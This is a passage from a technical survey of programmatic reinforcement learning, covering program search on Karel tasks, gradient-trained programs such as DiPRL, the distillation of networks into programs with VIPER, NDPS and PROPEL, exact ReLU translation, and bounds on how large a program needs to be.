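Chaining doubled the score at length 100, but the result was still far from a faithful copy.

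### Searching the programs directly

Carvalho, Tjhia and Lelis (2024), in *Reclaiming the Source of Programmatic Policies*, asked whether the map was useful. They ran ordinary hill climbing directly on programs, with 250 variants per step and a budget of one million programs. For comparison, they tried a stronger search on the map, a beam search that keeps several good candidates at once. The table includes four harder tasks introduced by Liu and colleagues.

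| Task | LEAPS | HPRL | Beam search on the map | Hill climbing on programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StairClimber | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Maze | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TopOff | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| FourCorners | 0.45 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Harvester | 0.45 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| CleanHouse | 0.18 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| DoorKey | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| OneStroke | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
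| Seeder | 0.51 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Snake | 0.23 | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.65 |

Hill climbing on programs matched or beat the other methods on every task and needed no prior training. It also produced each variant about 14 times faster because it did not have to run a decoder. On OneStroke and Seeder, beam search closed most or all of the gap while still searching the map, so the main weakness of LEAPS on those tasks was its search algorithm. On DoorKey and Snake, the problem seems to have been the map.

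To find out why, Carvalho and colleagues measured how often a climb gets stuck. They started 10,000 climbs from random programs, let each one run until no variant was better, and calculated

convergence rate (g) = share of climbs that reach a return of at least g

A low rate for a high g means that most climbs end at poor local maxima. The rate for programs was always at least as high as the rate for the map, and often much higher. Small differences in this rate can decide whether a search succeeds. Each climb tests at least 250 variants, so a budget of a million programs allows at most 4,000 climbs. The chance that at least one of 4,000 climbs succeeds is 98% if the rate is one in a thousand, but 4% if it is one in 100,000.

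On the DoorKey map, all the searches stopped at a local maximum of 0.5. The robot earns 0.5 for picking up a marker, which opens a door, and another 0.5 for reaching a goal in the next room. A program that only picks up the marker scores 0.5, and a small change to it rarely produces one that also reaches the goal.

The latent space contained better programs than the search had found from random starts. Carvalho and colleagues took a program that scored 0.94 and passed it through the encoder and decoder. The decoded program was much worse, but a search from that point reached 0.72, higher than from any of the 10,000 random starts.

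Carvalho and colleagues achieved the higher scores without allowing longer programs. They kept the limits that LEAPS had used, which were 45 tokens, a syntax tree four levels high and six uses of the rule that joins two statements. HPRL could build chains more than four times as long, yet it scored lower on all four hard tasks.

Nor was the most successful program always the longest. In Seeder, the robot has to put one marker on every square, and beam search solved the task with this program:

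```
while there is no marker here:
    put down a marker
    move
    move
    while there is a marker here:
        turn right
        move
```

It contains seven statements, counting each loop as one. Hill climbing found a program with 13 statements that also scored 1.00. Within the limits, these searches do not favour shorter programs, so a program may contain unnecessary code.

Later work tries to improve the candidate programs rather than the map. For instance, *Synthesizing Programmatic Reinforcement Learning Policies with Large Language Model Guided Search* (2024) uses a language model to guide the search on the same Karel tasks.

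### Giving programs a gradient

Qiu and Zhu (2022), in *Programmatic Reinforcement Learning without Oracles*, made programs smooth enough to train by gradient descent. An ordinary `if` runs either one branch or the other. Theirs blends the outputs of both:

output = σ(b) × (output of the `if` branch) + (1 − σ(b)) × (output of the `else` branch)

Here b is the value of the condition, a weighted sum of the observations, and σ(b) = 1/(1 + e^(−b)) converts it to a number between 0 and 1, which is the `if` branch's share of the output. Each branch contributes half when b is 0, and the `if` branch contributes 88% when b is 2. A small change to a weight in the condition therefore changes the output only slightly.

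Qiu and Zhu treated the program's structure the same way. Wherever the grammar offers a choice of rules, the algorithm keeps all the options and gives them weights that sum to 1. It alternates between improving the constants and improving these weights. At the end, it keeps the option with the largest weight at each choice, which leaves a single program, and trains that program's constants further. The computation needed to run the weighted mixture can grow exponentially with its depth, and they normally limited it to six levels.

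Their grammar makes the structure much easier to find than in the earlier tree example. Only the `else` branch can contain another `if`, so every program is a chain of conditions. Hu and colleagues, who use a very similar grammar, note that the depth alone determines the structure. With a depth limit of six, there are only six possible structures, and nearly all the remaining work is finding the constants, which gradient descent does well.

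One program steers a four-legged robot, the MuJoCo Ant, through a maze to one of three goals. Its inputs are the robot's position, the goal's position, an angle and a distance:

```
if weighted sum 1 of the inputs > 0:
    95% up, 5% left
else if weighted sum 2 of the inputs > 0:
    95% left, 5% right
else:
    87% right, 13% down
```

The program is short partly because "up", "down", "left" and "right" are neural networks already trained to walk in those directions. Qiu and Zhu also trained programs that use linear formulas instead of these networks. The table shows the robot's final distance from the goal as a fraction of its starting distance, so lower is better. The neural policy used for comparison is a network that combines the same four walking networks.

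| Task | Program with neural skills | Network with neural skills | Program with linear formulas | Average depth, with neural skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant Cross Maze | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.87 | 4.8 |
| Ant Random Goal | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.95 | 5.3 |
| HalfCheetah Hurdle | 0.03 | 0.43 | 0.57 | 3.1 |
| Pusher | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 3.5 |

The programs matched or beat the network when they used the neural skills, but the Ant barely got closer to its goal without them. The readable part of the program chooses a direction, and neural networks still control how the Ant walks.

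The search took fairly little training. On HalfCheetah Hurdle, finding and training the program took 0.5 million steps, compared with 1 million to train the same structure from scratch. On Ant Cross Maze, it took 8 million steps, compared with 4 million from scratch. Both are far fewer than training every possible structure separately would take if there were many.

### The loss from rounding

Reducing the blend to a single program can make it perform worse. If training ends with weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 on three programs, keeping only the program with the largest weight discards 60% of the blend. Hu and colleagues show that the resulting loss depends on the product of the share discarded and how much better the discarded programs' actions were than those of the program kept.

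They reran Qiu and Zhu's method and measured the return at each stage. The last column gives the results of their own method, DiPRL.

| Task | Blend | Single program | Single program after more training | DiPRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey (MiniGrid) | 0.63 | 0.32 | 0.66 | 0.95 |
| HalfCheetah Hurdle | 250 | −849 | −444 | 724 |
| Pusher2D | −82 | −103 | −80 | −79 |
| Ant CrossMaze | 363 | −506 | −224 | 220 |

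Further training repaired the damage on DoorKey and Pusher2D but not on the other two tasks. Qiu and Zhu had reported that their single programs recovered the performance of the blend. The results may differ because the two groups rounded differently. In Qiu and Zhu's maze program, the conditions still blend their branches after the structure is fixed. Hu and colleagues replaced such conditions with ordinary `if` statements, which is a larger change. For example, a condition with a value of 0.1 blends its branches 52% to 48%, but an ordinary `if` runs only the first branch.

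DiPRL avoids a sudden change by pushing the blend towards a single program during training. It measures how spread out the weights are with their entropy:

H = −Σ p_d log p_d

where p_d is the weight on the program of depth d. With six depths, H is about 1.79 when all have equal weight and 0 when one has all the weight. DiPRL subtracts a penalty from the training objective when H is above a target of about 0.18. At that target, rounding can discard at most 1 − e^(−H), or 16%, of the blend. In practice, the weights ended up almost entirely on one program.

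If the penalty is too weak, the blend remains spread out. With one small fixed penalty, the DoorKey score fell from 0.62 to 0.13 when the blend was rounded. If the penalty is too strong, training settles on a structure before trying the alternatives. DiPRL therefore increases the penalty while H is above the target and reduces it once H falls below. A target of exactly zero gave a final DoorKey score of 0.61, compared with 0.95 for the small positive target.

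Rounding can also lower the return when entropy is already low. On HalfCheetah Hurdle, Qiu and Zhu's method had put almost all its weight on one program before rounding, but the return still fell from 250 to −849. Hu and colleagues attribute this to the switch to ordinary `if` statements and to the randomness in the actions. Even with DiPRL, a single program may do worse than a blend, as on Ant CrossMaze, where the single program scored 220 and the blend scored 363.

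### Whether better search finds longer programs

DiPRL and its predecessor use the same language and depth limit, so comparing their final programs helps separate the effect of search from the effect of the language.

| Task | Earlier method, depth | Earlier method, return | DiPRL, depth | DiPRL, return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MountainCar | 1.3 | −172 | 3.7 | −111 |
| Acrobot | 2.3 | −89 | 4.3 | −80 |
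| DoorKey (MiniGrid) | 3.7 | 0.66 | 4.7 | 0.95 |
| LunarLander | 4.3 | 257 | 4.3 | 260 |
| CartPole | 4.0 | 500 | 4.7 | 500 |
| HalfCheetah Hurdle | 1.7 | −444 | 1.7 | 724 |

On MountainCar, Acrobot and DoorKey, the better search found deeper programs with higher returns, as we would expect if search had been keeping programs short. The figures are averages of only three runs, but the difference on MountainCar is large. On HalfCheetah Hurdle, the return rose without an increase in depth, so the improvement must have come from better constants or a better choice of actions within the same structure.

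Greater depth does not always help, however. DiPRL's CartPole programs had an average depth of 4.7, although a single `if` is enough for a perfect score. When Qiu and Zhu raised the depth limit from five levels to seven, the average depth of their Ant Cross Maze programs grew from 4.2 to 5.6, but the robot's final distance from the goal fell only from 0.10 to 0.07, which is within the variation between runs.

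Gradient methods have so far worked best for programs that are chains of conditions. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that DiPRL's language has no loops, so it may produce a worse program when a task requires repetition. Languages with loops, such as Karel's, contain too many abrupt changes for gradient descent, and Carvalho and colleagues conclude that finding programs in these languages still requires a search that changes the program piece by piece.

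## Copying a trained network into a program

A trained network can guide the search for a program by supplying a good action for every situation in a run. Fitting a program to those actions is much easier than finding one by trial and error, but a program that fits them closely can still get far less reward than the network.

### Why imitation is easier

Suppose a car takes 3,000 steps to complete a lap. The lap yields one lap time, but 3,000 pairs of an observation and the teacher's action. A synthesiser can compare a candidate program with all 3,000 pairs without running the simulator, and each mismatch shows where the candidate went wrong. The 2018 search of Verma and colleagues minimises this distance:

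distance = sum over recorded situations of |program's action − network's action|

A slightly better constant usually reduces the distance slightly. Its effect on the lap time is less predictable, because a small change in steering can determine whether the car finishes.

Copying also lets researchers train decision trees with standard software. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) used CART, a decades-old algorithm that grows a tree from labelled examples. On CartPole, a copied tree with a single question scored the maximum of 200, while an older method that trains trees by reinforcement learning had reached only 104 after 200,000 episodes.

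Bastani and colleagues took the idea from research on model compression, which suggested that large networks beat simpler models mainly because large networks are easier to train. If so, a simple model may be able to represent a good policy that it could not have learned from the reward, and a teacher can help it learn that policy.

### How small errors compound

The simplest form of copying is behaviour cloning, in which a learning algorithm fits a policy to a recording of what the teacher observes and does while controlling the system. The recording covers only situations the teacher got into, so one wrong action can take the copy into a situation the recording doesn't cover, where it is likely to make more mistakes.

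Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the resulting loss can grow with the square of the task's length. Let ε be the probability that the copy makes a mistake in a state the teacher visits, T the number of steps, and let each step cost between 0 and 1. Then

extra cost ≤ εT²

If a copy is right 99.9% of the time on the teacher's states (ε = 0.001) and runs for 1,000 steps (T = 1,000), the bound is 1,000. This is the highest cost possible, so the bound gives no useful guarantee.

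*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives an informal derivation. If the copy has probability ε of making a mistake at each step, the chance that its first mistake comes at step t is ε(1 − ε)^(t−1). If it never recovers, it loses that step and all later ones, which is T − t + 1 steps in a task of length T. Multiplying each loss by its probability and summing over t gives the average loss. For ε = 0.001, this is about 368 steps out of 1,000 but only about 5 out of 100, so the copy loses about 75 times as many steps on a task ten times as long.

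The picture improves if the copy has the same low error rate in the states it reaches itself. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proved that in this case

extra cost ≤ uεT

where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the teacher takes over straight afterwards. In the example εT is 1, so if a mistake costs at most five steps, the bound is 5 instead of 1,000. But u can be as large as T. If a single wrong turn sends a car off a cliff, the teacher can't recover either, and the bound returns to 1,000.

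These are worst cases, and cloning can do better. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* proves that no algorithm can avoid quadratic growth without further assumptions. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) identified such assumptions in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*. They trained the copy with logarithmic loss, −log p, where p is the probability the copy gives to the teacher's action. If the teacher is deterministic and policies apply the same rule at every step, their bound grows only in proportion to T. In experiments on Walker2d and the Atari game BeamRider, the reward lost, as a share of the total, did not increase with task length.

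Foster and colleagues' main results, however, assume that the class of candidate policies contains the teacher. That is reasonable when copying one network into another of the same size, but a class of ten-line programs rarely contains the policy of a network with hundreds of thousands of weights. They extend their results to classes without the teacher, but leave a thorough study of that case to later work.

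### Learning from the copy's own mistakes

Ross and colleagues proposed an algorithm called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, which collects examples in the states that the copy reaches:

1. Let the teacher control the system, and record its observations and actions.
2. Fit a copy to all the examples so far.
3. Let the copy control the system, and record what the teacher would have done in each state.
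4. Add these examples to the rest and repeat from step 2.
5. At the end, keep the copy that performed best in validation.

"A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning" reports a test of DAgger in a racing game, on a floating track that a kart can fall off. The copy was a linear controller that steered using a small image of the screen. With behaviour cloning, adding more laps by the human expert did not reduce the number of falls, because the laps were nearly identical and did not show how to recover from a mistake. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off after 15 rounds of about 1,000 examples each.

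In Super Mario Bros., the cloned controller often left Mario stuck against an obstacle. The expert always jumped from some distance away, so the recording had no example of what to do right next to an obstacle. DAgger's copies also got stuck in early rounds, but DAgger then added the expert's actions in those states to the training data.

DAgger needs a teacher that can supply actions for thousands of unfamiliar states. This is hard work for a person, but a network can do it quickly, so DAgger became the basis of most methods for copying networks into programs.

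### Weighting the states that matter

DAgger in its basic form treats every disagreement as equally bad. Bastani and colleagues changed this in their algorithm VIPER, which uses the teacher's own estimates of future return. V(s) is the return the teacher expects from state s. Q(s, a) is the return it expects after taking action a once and then continuing as usual. Each state gets the weight

weight(s) = V(s) − (lowest Q(s, a) over all actions a)

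In CartPole, if the pole is upright and the teacher's expected return is 200 with the best push and 199 with the worst, the state's weight is the difference, 1. If the pole is about to fall and the expected returns are 150 and 10, the weight is 140. VIPER runs the DAgger loop but draws its training examples in proportion to these weights, so the second state appears 140 times as often as the first in the tree learner's training data.

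Some teachers, including those trained with PPO, do not estimate Q. For these, VIPER replaces Q with the logarithm of the probability the network gives to each action. This treats the network's confidence as a sign that the choice matters, which is plausible but not guaranteed.

The weighting greatly affected the size of the trees. Bastani and colleagues looked for the smallest tree that reached a given score in Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21.

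| Score in Pong | Nodes with VIPER | Nodes with DAgger |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 | 127 |
| 20 | 127 | 3,459 |
| 21 | 769 | 7,967 |

The size of a copied program therefore depends on the copying method as well as the task. Most of DAgger's 7,967 nodes probably reproduce choices that hardly affect the score. VIPER's smaller trees were also quicker to verify. As the table shows, VIPER needed six times as many nodes to gain the last point for a perfect score.

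Robots with several motors needed much larger trees. VIPER's tree for HalfCheetah had 9,757 nodes, about 4,900 of them leaves, and achieved a return of 4,014, or 96% of the original network's 4,189. The 1,024-leaf tree in the pruning study kept 56% of its network's return. The extra leaves probably help, but the pruning study's network also had more than twice the return of VIPER's and may have been harder to copy.

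VIPER also lacks a full theoretical guarantee. Bastani and colleagues proved a bound for a general version of their algorithm, but the bound requires a learner with properties that no tree learner has. They describe the method as a heuristic when it is used with trees.

### Neurally Directed Program Search

The algorithm behind the 2018 racing program, Neurally Directed Program Search (NDPS), applies the same loop to programs built from a sketch:

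1. Drive one lap with the trained network and record the sensor readings and actions.
2. Generate a pool of programs that act like the network, run each one and start from the program with the highest reward.
3. Drive a lap with the current program, and add its readings to the data with the actions the network would have taken.
4. Generate programs with a similar structure, and move to the one closest to the network on all the data.
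5. Measure the new program's reward, and repeat from step 3 until the reward stops rising.

The network guides the search, but the starting program and the stopping point depend on the reward. Verma and colleagues did not aim to match the network perfectly, and the sketch would not have allowed it. They included step 2 because the result depended heavily on the starting program.

Without step 3, input augmentation, a twelve-hour search found no program that could finish a lap on either track. The network's recorded lap contained no example of a car heading for a wall, so the search had no information about how to steer away from one. On the easier track, searching with this fixed recording did worse than searching on reward alone, which had found a program that finished.

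### Where the return is lost

The distillation gap is the return lost between a teacher and the program copied from it. Some of it is a representation gap, which remains however good the copying is, because no program in the policy language behaves like the teacher. There may also be a fitting error, if the learner misses the closest program that the language does contain. How much return these disagreements cost depends on where they occur. Bastani and colleagues give the exact conversion:

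return lost = sum over steps of the average of [V(s) − Q(s, copy's action)]

The average is over the states that the copy visits. A disagreement adds nothing to the average if the teacher expects the same return from both actions, but adds a lot if one of them ends the episode.

They also constructed an example in which a nearly perfect copy earns nothing. An agent starts in the middle of a long corridor. The teacher walks left and, one square before the end, turns down a side passage to a reward of 300. A reward of slightly more than 299 sits at the right-hand end. A program that always goes left agrees with the teacher on every square it crosses except the one with the turning, but it earns 0. Always going right earns less than one point below the teacher's reward, even though it means disagreeing with the teacher almost everywhere.

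If the policy language contained only these two programs, a method that counted disagreements would choose "always left", the program closest to the teacher. The method would make no fitting error, but the program would lose the whole return. VIPER's weighting would favour "always right".

Orfanos and Lelis (2023) help to separate the causes on real tasks in *Synthesizing Programmatic Policies with Actor-Critic Algorithms and ReLU Networks*. They ran two versions of VIPER with trees of depth six, one with a fixed action at each leaf and the other with a linear formula at each leaf.

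| Task | Fixed actions | Linear formulas |
|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 771 | 4,600 |
| HalfCheetah | 1,763 | 3,485 |
| Hopper | 1,165 | 2,052 |
| Swimmer | 363 | 362 |
| Pendulum | −186 | −225 |

On Walker2d, changing only the leaves from fixed actions to linear formulas raised the return sixfold, so most of the first tree's loss came from what fixed actions couldn't represent. On Pendulum, the tree with linear formulas scored lower than the one with fixed actions. It could have matched that tree, since a linear formula can represent any fixed action, so its lower score must come from the fitting or from chance, as the runs varied widely.

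### PROPEL

NDPS and VIPER both copy a finished network, which may rely on behaviour that no short program can reproduce. Verma, Le and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning*, let the teacher and the program develop together instead. Their method, PROPEL, adds the output of a network f to that of a program π:

h(s) = π(s) + f(s)

If the program sets the accelerator to 0.30 and the network outputs 0.10, the car gets 0.40. The network only has to learn a correction to the program, and gradient descent can train it even though the program has no gradient. PROPEL alternates between two steps:

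1. **Update.** Keep the program fixed and train the network to reduce the expected total cost J of the combined policy. Each adjustment is f ← f − ηλ∇J(π + λf), where η is the step size and λ is a small number that limits the correction. In TORCS, the researchers used DDPG for this step.
2. **Project.** Treat the combined policy as a teacher and find a new program that imitates it, using DAgger-style rounds of data collection. Then discard the old program and return to step 1.

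The second step is called projection, a term from geometry. The update moves the policy outside the set of programs, to a better policy that programs may be unable to match exactly, and the projection returns it to a nearby program. NDPS and VIPER in effect project once, from a policy far from any program. PROPEL repeats both steps many times with small updates, so each teacher is only modestly better than an existing program.

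Verma and colleagues proved a bound on the regret, which is how much worse PROPEL's programs are on average than the best program in the language. After N rounds,

average cost − cost of best program = O(σ√(1/N + ε) + β)

Here O means "up to a constant factor", σ measures the noise in the gradient estimates and β is their systematic error. The symbol ε now stands for the projection error, which is the largest distance between the program found in step 2 and the closest one available. More rounds shrink 1/N but not ε, so a poor synthesiser sets a limit that extra training can't remove. With σ = 1, β = 0 and ε = 0.01, the expression is 0.14 after 100 rounds and never falls below 0.10. Projection errors do not, however, build up from round to round.

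The proof assumes that J is convex, so a blend of two policies never has a higher J than the average of their separate values. This can easily fail in driving. If one policy passes an obstacle on the left and another passes it on the right, averaging their steering sends the car straight into it. The bound also compares PROPEL with the best program, not with a network, so it does not cover the representation gap.

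### Lap times and crashes with PROPEL

Verma and colleagues ran each method 25 times on five TORCS tracks. Each entry below gives the median of the best lap times and the share of runs that crashed. A dash means more than half the runs crashed.

| Track | Network (DDPG) | NDPS program | VIPER tree | PROPEL program | PROPEL tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G-Track | 79 s, 24% | 108 s, 24% | 84 s, 24% | 94 s, 4% | 78 s, 4% |
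| E-Road | 90 s, 28% | 127 s, 28% | 88 s, 28% | 119 s, 4% | 79 s, 4% |
| Aalborg | 101 s, 40% | 163 s, 40% | 111 s, 40% | 147 s, 12% | 110 s, 16% |
| Ruudskogen | –, 68% | –, 68% | –, 68% | 125 s, 16% | 119 s, 24% |
| Alpine-2 | –, 92% | –, 92% | –, 92% | 257 s, 16% | 236 s, 36% |

NDPS and VIPER have exactly the same crash rates as the network, probably because each copy crashed or finished as its own network did. A method that copies a fixed teacher depends on the teacher having learned the task.

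PROPEL crashed much less often, but in these runs it started from a simple handwritten PID controller that never crashed and took between 244 and 403 seconds per lap. When the researchers started PROPEL from a DDPG network instead, 68% of runs crashed on Ruudskogen and 92% on Alpine-2, the same rates as for the network alone. The handwritten controller therefore accounts for much of PROPEL's reliability on the two hardest tracks, while PROPEL's training accounts for its speed.

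The tree results show that explicit rules can be fast. PROPEL's trees were as fast as the network on G-Track, faster on E-Road and 9% slower on Aalborg. Its PID programs were 19%, 33% and 46% slower than the network on those tracks. They closed about half of the gap between NDPS and the network on G-Track, but only a fifth to a quarter of the gap on the other two tracks. The remaining gap may come from limits on what PID programs can express, although a better synthesiser might also reduce it.

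The improvement did not require longer programs. One of PROPEL's accelerator programs has the same structure as the 2018 program, with one `if` and two PID controllers, and almost the same target engine speeds, 0.45 near the centre line and 0.39 elsewhere. However, the band that counts as near the centre line is eleven times as wide.

Verma and colleagues found larger gains on two classic control tasks.

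| Task | Network | VIPER tree | PROPEL tree | NDPS program | PROPEL program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MountainCar, continuous actions | 97 | 65 | 97 | 67 | 96 |
| Pendulum | −133 | −394 | −139 | −436 | −188 |

PROPEL used the same kinds of program and recovered 82% to 98% of the return lost by copying the trained network. On these tasks, limits on what the programs could express therefore explained at most a small part of the loss.

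But the older methods may have performed unusually badly here. When Orfanos and Lelis ran them on Pendulum, VIPER scored −186 and NDPS −147. They left PROPEL out of their own comparison because Qiu and Zhu had reported that NDPS outperformed PROPEL on a wider set of control tasks, including MuJoCo robots. PROPEL's advantage may therefore be limited to TORCS and a few simple problems, or to particular implementations.

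### Translating a network exactly

Orfanos and Lelis avoided the copying loss altogether by translating the network into a program that gives the same output for every input. Their method works for networks whose units compute max(0, x), known as ReLU units. Such a unit is either off, with an output of 0, or on, with an output equal to a weighted sum of its inputs. An `if` statement can express both cases. For example, a network with one unit that computes 2 × max(0, v) − 1 from a velocity v becomes:

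```
if v <= 0:
    return -1
else:
    return 2*v - 1
```

With more units, the program tests them one after another. Once the tests have determined which units are on, the rest of the network only adds and multiplies by constants, so the result is one linear formula. The program is an oblique decision tree with a test for each unit along every path and a formula at each leaf.

Orfanos and Lelis trained a very small policy network alongside a large critic with two layers of 256 units each. The critic can be large because it is used only in training and does not become part of the program. For MountainCar with continuous actions, a policy network with a single unit was enough. After the researchers removed terms with almost no effect, the program accelerated left if the car was moving left, and otherwise accelerated right. This simplified program scored 92.2, compared with 92.8 for the full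 version. A score of 90 counts as solving the task.

An exact translation can be long because each additional unit can double the number of paths. Six units give up to 64 leaves, and 32 units give up to 4.3 billion. Most combinations of units being on or off never occur, so for the larger networks Orfanos and Lelis kept only the branches that the network used while running. The last column gives estimates of how many branches remained.

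| Task | NDPS | Qiu and Zhu's method | Translated, 6 units | Translated, 32 units | Branches, 32 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 3,569 | 10,773 | 7,741 | 11,428 | 2,000 |
| Walker2d | 3,672 | 5,178 | 4,797 | 5,238 | 340 |
| Hopper | 1,646 | 3,535 | 3,715 | 3,749 | 680 |
| Ant | 4,875 | 5,680 | 4,263 | 5,665 | 2,200 |
| Swimmer | 335 | 340 | 366 | 271 | 190 |
| BipedalWalker | 273 | 274 | 297 | 301 | 5,000 |
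| Pendulum | −147 | −145 | −137 | −142 | 260 |

The translated programs beat NDPS on most tasks, by a factor of two or more on HalfCheetah and Hopper. Qiu and Zhu's method, which also trains programs without a teacher, did about as well as the translations. The methods that copied a separate teacher therefore earned less return on HalfCheetah and Hopper than programs of similar depth can earn.

But translation can't improve on the original network. On Ant, a network with six units earned less reward than NDPS, and on Swimmer the larger network earned less than the smaller one. Any loss in performance now comes from training a small network. Orfanos and Lelis found it easier on some tasks to train a larger one and remove branches afterwards.

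For HalfCheetah, the program is explicit but much longer than the network it replaces. Each leaf needs a formula for each of the six motors, and each formula has 18 numbers, one per observation plus a constant. With about 2,000 leaves, the formulas contain more than 200,000 numbers, not counting the tests. If the 32 units form a single layer, the original network has only 774 numbers, which makes the program nearly 300 times as long.

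Removing branches also means the program no longer matches the network in every situation. Orfanos and Lelis removed the branches that did not come up while the network ran, but the program could need one of them in an emergency that did not arise in those episodes.

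## How large a program a task needs and how large a reader can follow

The same behaviour can take thousands of branches in one policy language and a few formulas in another. Translating a 32-unit HalfCheetah network into nested `if` statements gave about 2,000 branches, yet a linear law with 102 coefficients can make that robot run fast. Researchers have also limited program size so that people could read the programs. A program's length is therefore poor evidence of how large a program the task needs, unless we also know the language and any size limit.

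### One rule in three languages

Suppose the best action is the sum of d sensor readings, a = x₁ + … + x_d, where each reading lies between −1 and 1, and a program must always come within e of it. In an ordinary tree with a fixed action at each leaf, every leaf covers a box of situations with sides w₁, …, w_d. Across that box the sum varies by w₁ + … + w_d, so one fixed action can be close enough everywhere only if the sides add up to at most 2e. A box with that total has the largest volume when its sides are equal, and the volume is then (2e/d)^d. All the situations together have a volume of 2^d, so the tree needs at least this many leaves:

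2^d / (2e/d)^d = (d/e)^d

With four sensors and an allowed error of 0.2, this is 20⁴, or 160,000. A tree that cuts each sensor's range into 20 equal parts has exactly that many leaves.

An oblique tree can split on the sum itself, which runs from −4 to 4, so 20 leaves with actions 0.4 apart cover the range. A program in a language with formulas needs only the four terms x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄.

Trees do better on other rules. If the right action is 1 when a reading is positive and −1 when it is negative, a tree needs only one question. No linear formula can keep its error below 1, because its output hardly changes between a reading just below zero and one just above.

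The count of 160,000 is for a program that must be accurate in every possible situation, but a controller meets only some of them. HalfCheetah has 17 readings, and for a sum of that many the formula gives about 6 × 10³² leaves. Yet the VIPER tree for HalfCheetah kept 96% of its network's return with about 4,900. A running robot repeats similar movements, so most combinations of readings probably never occur.

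### Optimal programs for mazes

For some simple tasks, researchers have proved that an optimal program of limited size exists. Mansour, Moshkovitz and Rudin (2022), in *There is no Accuracy-Interpretability Tradeoff in Reinforcement Learning for Mazes*, studied mazes with k rectangular obstacles, in which an agent moves up, down, left or right and wants the shortest route to a goal. Their method has three steps:

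1. Extend the sides of every obstacle into lines across the whole maze, and draw two more lines through the goal. The lines divide the maze into rectangles that are either completely free or completely blocked.
2. Calculate the shortest route to the goal from every point where two lines cross.
3. From inside a rectangle, go to the corner that gives the shortest total route, then continue from corner to corner.

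Mansour and colleagues proved that this route is always optimal. An oblique tree can follow it by repeatedly halving the list of lines until it locates the agent's rectangle, then comparing the corners. In d dimensions the rectangle becomes a box with 2^d corners, so the tree's depth is O(log k + 2^d).

With 100 obstacles, there are up to 201 lines in each direction. It takes eight questions to locate the agent between two vertical lines, eight more to locate it between two horizontal ones, and a few others to choose the corner and direction, or about 20 in all. The whole tree is much larger, because the lines form up to 202 × 202 = 40,804 rectangles and each free rectangle has its own leaves.

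Mansour and colleagues measured complexity by depth alone, and so concluded that interpretability requires no trade-off in mazes. Kohler and colleagues object that a tree isn't necessarily understandable to people. Depth also grows quickly with the number of dimensions. Mansour and colleagues suggest that a maze could represent drug treatment, with dose limits as obstacles, but with ten drugs each box would have 1,024 corners to compare.

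### What a loop saves

Shabadi, Fijalkow and Matricon (2024), in *Programmatic Reinforcement Learning: Navigating Gridworlds*, allowed loops. Their agent moves across a square divided into polygonal regions, each of which permits only certain directions, and tries to reach a target region in as few moves as possible. In one example with five regions, the agent has to spiral inwards around the target, crossing four diagonal borders on each lap. The program is, in simplified form:

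```
repeat:
    from border 1: go to the target if possible, otherwise to border 2
    from border 2: go to border 3
    from border 3: go to border 4
    from border 4: go to border 1
until at the target
```

The full version also specifies which end of each border to aim for. A list of moves would grow with every lap, while the loop stays the same length.

The program's position in its sequence of loops also works as memory. In another example, the shortest path crosses one region twice, moving right the first time and left the second. A policy that assigns one direction to each region can't follow that path.

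Shabadi and colleagues proved that an optimal program never needs more than a constant times R⁴ instructions, where R is the number of regions. There are at most R² borders, and the program starts a new loop each time the path reaches a border for the first time. The first loop needs at most 12 instructions, the second 24 and so on, so the total is at most 6R²(R² + 1). For five regions, the limit is 3,900 instructions, but the spiral program has 11 lines. In the proof, each coordinate counts as one unit of size, however many digits it has.

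The theorem covers only optimal programs. Shabadi and colleagues leave open whether much smaller programs could solve the task in nearly as few moves, which is the more useful question for an engineer willing to accept slightly worse performance.

### How the loss shrinks with depth

*Scheduling That Speaks* includes a theorem about that trade-off for programs made of nested `if` statements. For the best program of depth d,

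best possible return − program's return ≤ (L_V + L_Q)/(1 − γ) × c^d

Here γ is the discount factor, and L_V and L_Q limit how quickly the expected return can change with the situation. Each question must split a region of situations into two parts whose diameters are at most c times the region's diameter, where c is below 1.

After d questions, any two situations that lead to the same leaf are therefore at most c^d apart. An action that is best in one of them falls short of the best action in the other by at most (L_V + L_Q) × c^d. Adding up these losses over all future steps gives the factor 1/(1 − γ).

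With L_V = L_Q = 1, γ = 0.99 and c = 0.5, the limit is 200 × 0.5^d, which falls below 0.1 at depth 11. But one question can halve a region's diameter only when there is a single input. With five inputs, as in the study's programs, it takes five questions to halve every side of a region, so the same precision requires a depth of about 55. A complete tree of that depth has 3.6 × 10¹⁶ leaves. The theorem also fails where the expected return jumps, such as at the edge of a cliff.

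### Scheduling with a program of depth four

The programs in the study are far smaller than that. Its system, ProRL, schedules work in a factory. Each job is a series of operations on particular machines, and the aim is to finish the last job as early as possible. The program doesn't assign operations directly. At each step it picks one of five standard dispatching rules, such as "take the job with the most work remaining". One of the programs it found is:

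```
if 1.00 + 0.79*LD - 0.84*AM + 1.20*AO - 0.84*JD - 1.84*ST > 0:
    take the job with the most work remaining
else if -1.11 - 0.24*LD + 1.66*AM + 1.35*AO - 1.98*JD + 1.46*ST > 0:
    take the job with the fewest operations remaining
else:
    take the job with the shortest next operation
```

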